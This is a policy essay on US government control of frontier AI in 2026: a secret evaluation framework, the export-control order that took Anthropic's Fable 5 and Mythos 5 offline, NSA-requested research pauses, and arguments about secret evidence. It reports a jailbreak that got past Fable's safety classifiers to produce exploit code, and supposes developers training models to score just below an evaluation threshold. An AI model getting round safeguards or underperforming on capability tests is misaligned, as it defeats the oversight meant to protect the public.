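The first was to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency share this work. The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials.

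That phrase is ambiguous. Read literally, it refers to the choice of threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover decisions about individual models as well, so the NSA director would both write the standard and decide which models meet it. The article objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake, and proposes outside assessors. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, read the order as also letting the NSA director decide when to share test results with developers and researchers. The order provides for sharing "as appropriate" but doesn't make clear who decides what is appropriate.

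The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners.

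The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, though press accounts often describe it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so a covered model could reach the public much more than 30 days after the government first sees it.

The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance. Its final section gives no one a right to enforce any part of the order in court.

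### The framework that nobody published

A White House official announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Staff briefed the industry the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions, who said that there was no plan to release the document and that only participating companies would get the details.

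Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended the briefing with "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that Google also attended, and cited a source who counted only a handful of companies in the room. Nolan also collected leaked details of the framework, which differs from the order in several ways.

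| | Executive Order 14409 | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that reach a threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks |
| Who decides or reviews | The NSA director makes the determination | Officials from across the administration run the review |
| State of the model | May still be in development | As close to launch-ready as possible |
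| Access by the developer's own staff | Not mentioned | Limited during the review |

According to Nolan's source, officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". If so, even companies that had been briefed couldn't be sure which models the framework covered.

The government has given little public justification for withholding the framework. Forlini could not establish whether officials wanted to protect national security, avoid advice from outside experts, or do something else. The order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework. Keeping parts of the framework secret is plausibly justified, since a description of where the government stores unreleased models could help someone steal them. It is harder to see why the definitions, deadlines and application process need the same protection.

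Smaller developers complained that the largest companies were shaping the rules in private. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their developers avoid a review but fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. Some didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. The exclusion is also odd on security grounds, because it leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most.

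Groups that rarely agree about AI criticized the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected that a public safety rulebook can't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes such rules, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in a civilian-led framework, argued that an agency the public can see and question should do the work.

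The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). At the end of September, Trump met the heads of several AI companies and announced a voluntary safety pact (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, 2026). But outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it, Conner wrote on October 13 in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

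### How voluntary it is

In law, the word "voluntary" is accurate. The order imposes no duty on developers and no penalty for staying out.

But the ban on mandatory licensing only prevents officials from using the order's frontier-model section to create a licensing requirement. The order expressly preserves the powers they already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

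The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that this made the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every other developer saw what could happen. It points out that OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model two weeks later at the government's request. The center firmly opposes the administration, but the sequence of events is public and the think tank's inference is reasonable. Both events happened before the framework was finished, so they show that the government could pressure a developer without it, but they can't show how officials treat a company that declines to join.

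The secrecy also makes the choice to take part less free. A company that missed the August briefing can't study the terms before deciding. It has to approach the government first, which reveals that it may have a model worth reviewing.

### Did officials silence the government's testing center?

Developers might get some idea of the secret benchmark from public tests. The government's center for these tests is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted that the story relied on unnamed sources.

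Two members of Congress wrote to the administration about the story. On June 26, Budd asked officials to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, asked the commerce secretary to explain why CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports". Both letters cite press coverage for the claim, and neither quotes an instruction.

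CAISI's website shows that any pause was short or partial. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on July 8 and published its key findings. Later that month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of another Chinese model. Because both reports are about Chinese models, we can't tell from them whether officials were holding back results on American ones. Khanna also complained, more narrowly, that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

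The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of models that may endanger national security. The center could therefore publish reports alongside the NSA's classified work, but the mandate doesn't require it to.

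Such reports can help a developer judge roughly how capable its own model is. CAISI found, for example, that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. A developer can test its model against these two, but it still won't know what threshold the NSA has set.

### Which AI developers can read their standard?

The government also publishes a general rule for nuclear plants and keeps the details secret, so defenders of the AI order could cite those plants as a precedent. But a plant operator can read the details that apply to its own plant. The NRC has little choice but to share them, because guards can't prepare for a truck bomb of unknown size.

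AI developers are in a weaker position. Companies taking part in the framework can read it, or at least learn what it contains, but they may not have access to the classified benchmark and threshold. The order lets officials share "assessments" with developers and researchers, which might mean only the results for a particular model, and it doesn't require them to share the threshold with anyone. Officials may have shown the threshold to cleared employees at the largest companies, but Nolan's account of the briefing doesn't mention it, and her source didn't get clear definitions of much more basic terms. Everyone else has only the text of the order and the leaks.

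Clearances widen the gap. A nuclear plant has a security department whose senior staff can get clearance, and the NRC already knows every plant it regulates. Anyone with enough money and computing power can develop AI, so the government may not know in advance who will build the next model that crosses the threshold. Most employees of AI labs don't have clearance, as a critic pointed out in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Many are foreign citizens, who generally can't get it. Even if the NSA briefed a company's security chief, that person might not be allowed to explain the threshold to the engineers training the model.

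There is one good reason to treat AI developers differently from nuclear plant operators. A plant operator that knows the threat will build stronger defenses, as the NRC wants, but a developer that knows the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold while leaving it nearly as dangerous. This is a reason to hide the test questions, as examiners do, but a weaker reason to hide the threshold level of ability. The NSA could describe that level in general terms, or name a released model that exceeds it, without revealing the questions.

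Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a particular model is covered, much as arms manufacturers can ask whether a product is on the Munitions List. This is a partial substitute for seeing the threshold. For a developer that needs to know about only one model, a quick and reliable answer might be almost as good.

The order lets developers ask while a model is still in development, when the answer could affect how they build it and when they plan to sell it. If the reports about the framework are right, officials would rather see models that are nearly ready to launch. By then the developer has spent most of the money and may have promised customers a release date.

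## Secret orders and private requests to one company

Officials worried about one company's product can write to that company instead of making a rule for the whole industry, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. Since then, officials have reportedly asked AI companies to stop certain work without sending an order.

### The is-informed letter

An exporter usually learns whether it needs a license by checking its product and customer against published rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also impose a license requirement privately, by sending the company an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately and without public comment, even if no published rule would have covered the sale.

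The bureau gets this power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and from Part 744 of its regulations, which restricts exports according to who will use them and for what. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the usual case, in which officials suspect that an export could help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.22 gives the bureau a similar power over products that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

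According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and they often precede a broader public rule. A letter can stop shipments while officials are still drafting the rule. In August 2022, for example, Nvidia told investors that it now needed a license to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, and the public chip rule followed in October.

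The government doesn't publish these letters. A public notice could alert a suspect customer, or reveal how officials came to suspect that customer. But the recipient may have its own reasons to disclose a letter, as Nvidia did, so the secrecy depends partly on the company.

A letter needs agreement from fewer officials than most export decisions do. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July 2026 that it can send a letter without formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. Unlike the members of the Entity List committee, officials outside Commerce may never see the evidence behind a letter.

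### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organizations that use it to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added strong safeguards against its use for hacking, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests.

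Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, or a way around those safeguards. The administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed, according to an official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic did not mention this request in either of its two public accounts of the episode.

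Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. He ordered the company to get a license before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access to it, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

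Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off that night for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not target.

Lutnick cited section 744.22 and a provision of the 2018 Act that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology. He didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he identified no military intelligence use of the models, and that he used a power that covers a short list of countries to restrict foreigners of every nationality.

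For four days outsiders had only Anthropic's description of the letter, so Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, had to infer which law Commerce was using. After Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, lawyers could compare it with the regulations.

That week more than 100 cybersecurity leaders and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order, SC World reported. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that they did not dispute that such models can find security flaws and write working attacks, but objected that other available models can do the same.

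Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Among other things, they asked who had tested the models, whether unrestricted rivals had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They offered to discuss the answers in a classified session if necessary.

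On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). About 100 American organizations regained access. Lutnick withdrew the whole license requirement on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

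Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also promised the government early access to its strongest models. Anthropic described some of these commitments as work it was already doing, so an outsider can't tell which of them resulted from the order.

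### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. He said the jailbreak gave users something with the "operability of a cyber weapon". In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they reluctantly used export controls as a last resort.

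The worry was reasonable. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model with safeguards. Officials had just learned of a way around those safeguards and couldn't be sure how much more it would let users do, and Fable was already on sale to the public.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later explained that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could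 write the same exploit code.

Nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the government's standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress had set out in law and that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

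Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the Amazon researchers had extracted nothing unusual, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have extracted with the same method, which is what officials had to worry about. A government test on harder targets might have settled that question. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", but gave no details. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing center.

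That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12, or Kessler may have meant a different assessment.

The order also covered more than the stated worry. A way around Fable's safeguards is not a reason to restrict Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted users. Officials may have had a separate objection to foreigners using Mythos, but Lutnick's letter doesn't contain one.

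Some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, according to Rozenshtein. A published threshold would have let outsiders test this suspicion by checking which other models exceeded it. Because the letter was private, the four House members had to ask whether any other developer had received one.

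The known evidence was a private company's research report, not classified intelligence, and Anthropic had read what it believed to be that report. The government mainly kept secret the order itself and the reasoning behind it.

### Is using a hosted model an "export"?

Fable's users send text to a company's servers and get text back, without ever receiving a copy of the model. If this kind of access isn't an export, this law gave Commerce no power over most of the people it cut off.

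Rozenshtein explains that the weights are the easiest part of a model to treat as controlled technology, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Fable's weights never leave the servers, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees at Anthropic but not ordinary users. It might also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

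To reach ordinary users, Commerce has to argue that letting someone query a model "releases" the model's technology, and its past positions make that difficult. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to technology is necessarily a release. It also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which are still on the bureau's website.

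In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters evidently thought Commerce lacked this power.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal the model. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the risk of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer a release.

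Another theory, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, developing or using a controlled item, and they already control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify. This theory comes closest to what officials feared. But Lutnick restricted whole models, including harmless uses such as help with recipes and tax forms, and named no controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, which was already in dispute.

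Even if using a model is an export, Commerce would have to justify a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown finds some public evidence for the fear that foreign military intelligence services would want these models, but says it is unprecedented to require a license for every foreigner, regardless of country or use. Commerce's procedure could also be challenged. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later testified that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and that their review wasn't required.

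### Legion's lawsuit

On June 23 a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in the federal district court in Washington and asked for its access back while the case went on, to prevent the destruction of its business, according to Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored* (2026). Legion makes software for lawyers and is a US firm with Canadian developers, according to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

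Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. It also argued that Fable is "informational material", a category, including books and films, that Congress has protected from some trade restrictions.

Anthropic knew more about the evidence than any customer did, but the Taiwanese report *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (商傳媒, 2026) noted that the company was not a party to the suit. It was negotiating with Commerce and publicly thanked the administration for its cooperation. This was probably the quickest way to get its models back, but it left the legal challenge to a small firm that had no part in the talks.

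Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court had little left to strike down. No ruling or dismissal in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to have been reported since. Commerce could therefore send a similar letter to another developer without a court having decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

### Requests with no order behind them

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after such a request. On June 26, the day of the partial Mythos release, it announced that only government-approved partners would get the model at first, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" toward a wider launch.

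In July, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler gave other developers a reason to cooperate, replying that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

The December reports about encryption describe a larger intervention, but on thinner evidence. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that the administration then asked them to pause this work. VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, couldn't establish whether all three companies paused. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory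 regime", though he approved of it.

Reuters published more detail a day later, in a story that Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one source said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, let the NSA see significant code-breaking results first, and limit how customers use the models for cryptography. Reuters couldn't determine whether the NSA meant the rules as formal requirements.

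| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, publicly |
| OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models to find weaknesses in common encryption | Both companies, in a joint statement |
| The NSA asked three companies to pause cryptography research | Two unnamed sources in Geo News; VandeHei reports a similar request from the administration |
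| The NSA has proposed clearances and a first look at results | The same two unnamed sources |
| The administration rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, who doesn't identify his sources |

The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). It described its work with the companies as a joint defense against foreign spies. This broad denial leaves open whether the agency asked anyone to pause a particular line of research, since an agency could do that and still believe it wasn't slowing technology down.

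The pause itself probably happened. Reuters, Axios and The New York Times all reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped work at the NSA's request, although they may have shared some sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to decide how companies handle such research and "who sees what when". He would have had little reason to say this if the government had not been involved.

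The claim about rejected models is much weaker. VandeHei doesn't name a model, company or date, or explain how officials rejected the models. He may be counting Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6, whose troubles were already public, or he may know of models the public has never heard of.

### What a request leaves to review

Critics could challenge Lutnick's letter in detail because it had a date, a recipient, two legal citations and a definite prohibition. Legion could sue over it within eleven days, House members could ask about its legal basis section by section, and lawyers could show that the regulation it cited concerned only some countries. Another letter recorded when the restriction ended.

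Officials don't have to cite a law when they make a request, so it is hard to show that they have exceeded their legal authority. A company that agrees has formally made its own decision. A customer waiting for a delayed model, or a researcher whose project has stopped, may suspect that the government was responsible but have no document to prove it. If officials made the request by phone, even an auditor with the right clearance would depend on the notes and memories of the people on the call.

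A request may also have no clear end. One of Geo News's sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

Private action has advantages when officials are in a hurry. Commerce restricted Fable three days after its release, while the connected-vehicle rule took about ten months from the first request for public information to the final text. Commerce could also loosen its order in stages, starting with the organizations it trusted most. A request can be even faster, because officials don't have to find a legal basis or draft a license requirement. It can also apply to work that export law may not cover, such as mathematical research inside a company.

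A private request is also easier to keep secret. Lutnick's letter reached the press within four days. If an order to stop encryption research had leaked in October, foreign intelligence services would have learned that there was something worth looking for, weeks before the NSA told American networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption.

This reason for secrecy became much weaker on December 2, when the NSA's public warning let anyone guess that AI had found something. The government could then have published the general terms of the pause, such as which kinds of research it covered and how long it would last, without describing the mathematics.

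Open debate would be useful, because it isn't obvious that a pause helps. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". A clearance requirement would also be hard on foreign experts who work for American AI companies. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could no longer read their own work if the government classified it.

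## Can a rule be justified to people who cannot see the evidence?

The companies that obeyed these rules, letters and requests often had to take officials' word that the danger was real. Their customers usually knew even less. Someone who thinks the government may ask this of people could argue as follows:

1. Some threats are serious enough to justify regulation.
2. Publishing the evidence for some of them would make the threat worse or expose a source.
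3. Waiting for public evidence would cost too much.
4. Someone independent can check the evidence in secret.
5. So the government may bind people by a rule without proving to them that it is needed.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that checking the evidence on people's behalf can replace showing it to them. Philosophers have argued about this assumption more than the others.

### Is the threat real?

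A rule based on a classified threat assessment is justified only if the particular threat it addresses exists, is serious, and would shrink if people obeyed the rule. A reader without a clearance often can't check any of this. Officials may sincerely believe an assessment that is wrong, as many did with the 2002 assessments of Iraq's weapons. Others may cite a threat to protect a domestic industry.

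A defender of such a rule can answer that public facts often provide much of the justification. Anyone could confirm what Kaspersky's software was able to do and what Russian law allowed, so only a small part of the case depended on secret evidence.

Secrecy can also make the assessment worse. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, argues that officials who never have to give reasons to outsiders are more prone to bias and groupthink. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, gives the example of the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013. Computer scientists soon showed that the program's rules probably let analysts look through the call histories of millions of people, although officials had tagged only a few thousand numbers as suspicious. Lawyers raised constitutional objections that the secret court supervising the program had apparently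 never considered. Those oversights concerned the program's effects and legality, but a closed group assessing a threat can miss things in the same way.

### Would publishing the evidence do harm?

Disclosing the evidence behind a rule would sometimes plainly do harm. A report of a private conversation can reveal which of the people present was the informant, and a detailed account of a break-in at a water utility would help the next intruder. A foreign intelligence service can also piece together details that look harmless on their own, an idea known as the mosaic theory. Pozen accepts that this happens but objects that the theory sets no natural limit on what can be withheld. Withholding these details also stops citizens and allies from piecing them together.

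Officials classify far too much, so their opinion that publication would be harmful proves little by itself. Koppuzha's *Secrets and Security* (2017) collects official admissions of this overclassification going back to 1956.

| Year | Who | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | A Defense Department report | Over-classification "has reached serious proportions" |
| 1970 | A Defense Science Board task force | Officials could cut classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent |
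| 1994 | The Joint Security Commission | The classification system "has grown out of control" |
| 2004 | Two senior officials responsible for intelligence and secrecy | Almost half of classified documents were over-classified |

Koppuzha also reports that the number of documents classified each year rose from about 11 million in 2000 to 23 million in 2008 and 95 million in 2012. Pozen describes the 2008 figure more exactly as a count of "classification activities", which include copying old secrets into new documents. By 2017 the count had fallen to about 49 million. These totals don't measure how much material was classified unnecessarily. The estimate of almost half does, but it was two officials' judgment about the whole system, and reports that name informants may well deserve secrecy more often than routine memos do.

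Koppuzha blames over-classification partly on how easy it is to classify information and how rarely anyone reviews those decisions. Officials also have an incentive to over-classify, because classification can hide embarrassing information. She argues that courts strengthen this incentive when they let agencies rely on classified evidence without revealing any of it. A regulator has a similar incentive, because people can't submit damaging comments on a classified annex they haven't read.

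Officials have sometimes overestimated the harm from disclosure. Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, recalls that for years they refused to publish the legal rules for collecting phone records in bulk, saying that terrorists would learn to evade the program. After Snowden's leak, Congress replaced it with a narrower program under a public law, and the administration still expected to get the information it needed. Congress also wrote President George W. Bush's warrantless wiretapping program into law after leaks exposed it, and officials went on praising its results. Both examples concern general rules, so they don't suggest that an agency can safely name its informants.

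Much therefore depends on the level of detail. Manes argues that general statements of a rule rarely reveal an operation, while very specific ones may. The same applies to evidence, so an agency can often say that intruders used AI models against water utilities without saying which utilities or how it found out. Goitein adds that officials can write documents with publication in mind, keeping the sensitive facts separate, as the surveillance court began to do after Snowden's leaks. A regulator that hasn't tried this cannot credibly insist that all its evidence must stay secret.

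### What does waiting cost?

AI researchers have argued about how much evidence regulators should wait for, though mostly without considering secret evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) that policy should rest on scientific evidence and also help produce it, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting outside researchers. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that regulators who demand strong proof will neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

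The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Casper and his coauthors wanted regulators to begin by finding out more about AI's risks, and proposed 15 goals for doing so. Bommasani's group also wanted policy to produce evidence. They disagree about how much else a government should do in the meantime.

Casper's argument is for acting on incomplete evidence, which doesn't have to be secret. A defender of secret evidence can still borrow it. If public proof that AI helps intruders would come only after a city lost its water supply, it would be reasonable to act earlier on what intelligence agencies know. But when a regulator acts on weak public evidence, everyone can see how weak it is, and researchers can try to improve it. They can't do that with a classified report. Both papers call for more evidence that researchers can examine, and a rule based on secret evidence doesn't provide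 any.

Acting early can also do harm. The June order against Anthropic, for example, cut off even Americans' access to Fable. An agency can limit this harm by giving an early rule an end date. It can also set a date for reconsidering the secrecy, since urgency may explain why it published nothing before it acted, but not why the evidence is still secret five years later.

### Who can check the evidence?

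An independent checker has to see the evidence, understand it and be free to disagree with the agency. Judges are free to disagree but seldom know much about malware or foreign armies. Members of Congress can be just as independent, but according to Manes they typically have to read secret information in a secure room, often without expert staff, and can't discuss it freely even with colleagues. Voters also don't reward them for fixing a problem that nobody has heard of. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the original sponsors of the Patriot Act, said he would not have voted to renew it in 2011 if he had known how officials were using it to collect phone records. The Justice Department had apparently made its interpretation of the act available to Congress by then, but few members learned what it meant.

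In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that this problem has no neat solution. The public can't easily tell whether a committee that approves a secret program has examined it carefully or just gone along with it. Leaks inform the public, but leakers are self-appointed and may have their own motives.

In *Secret Reason-Giving*, Deeks makes a modest case for checks inside the government. She argues that officials make better decisions, and accept more limits, when they have to give reasons, even in secret. The audience for those reasons includes the people who carry out the decision, later administrations, foreign allies, and an imagined public that might one day read the file. She compares secret reasons with no reasons at all, and accepts that public reasons are almost always better. In a later article, she urged Congress to resist an administration policy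 that would limit the classified explanations lawmakers receive. Manes has less faith in purely internal checks, because officials take more care when they expect outsiders to review their work.

AI could make classified threat assessments harder to review. Deeks's *The Double Black Box* (2025) is about security agencies that already work in secret and are adopting AI systems whose reasoning is hard to explain. If an agency relied on such a system to assess a threat, a reviewer with full clearance could read the entire file and still not know why the system reached its conclusion.

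Someone defending a particular rule should therefore be able to say who checked the evidence, how much of it they saw, and what would have happened if they had disagreed. For example, the FCC did not act as a check on the drone determination, because it had no power to reject it.

### Can a private check replace public proof?

Even if a competent reviewer reads all the evidence and agrees with the agency, the people who must obey the rule still haven't seen that evidence. They just have the reviewer's opinion to rely on as well as the agency's.

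The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses a test that Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795, under which an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. Kant reasoned that if someone can't admit to a principle without everyone opposing it, that can only be because it threatens everyone with injustice.

The test applies to the principle behind an action, so the action itself can be kept secret. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the suspects would leave. The raid isn't unjust, though, because police can openly defend the principle of raiding criminals without warning. Similarly, a government could announce that it will sometimes ban products on evidence it can't publish, if an independent reviewer agrees. It could not announce that it will invoke secret threats whenever it wants to protect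 domestic manufacturers, because nobody would believe it the next time it cited one.

Kant meant the test only to rule out unjust principles, so a policy can pass and still be wrong. The encyclopedia also points out a weakness in his examples, which is that a ruler too powerful to resist could announce almost any principle without defeating his own purpose.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held nearly the opposite view, that secrecy could make right an action that would be wrong if done openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. Modern officials rarely say such things, but Manes suspects that some secrecy is motivated by a similar belief that a well-meaning public would misunderstand a useful program and destroy it. He answers that since 2001, Congress has often approved controversial security programs with minor changes after they became public.

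John Rawls asked for more than Kant did. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that officials should decide the most basic political questions using facts and ways of reasoning that citizens in general can assess. A classified report fails that requirement because most citizens cannot see it. A defender could reply that banning a brand of drone is not such a basic question. That seems right, but the reply seems weaker when applied to a general power to restrict people's livelihoods without telling them why.

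Public approval of officials' power to rely on secret evidence may be the best available answer. Pozen takes up a distinction that the political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied to government. A secret is "shallow" if citizens know that officials are withholding something, and "deep" if they don't know even that. Citizens can challenge a shallow secret because they know what to ask about. They can also decide in advance, through their representatives, which kinds of secrets officials may keep, and judge the results later. Thompson calls openness about the secrecy itself "second-order publicity".

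Pozen argues that this defense fails for deep secrets, because people can't meaningfully agree to actions they will never know anything about. He compares such agreement to voting to give up the right to vote. In practice, he treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

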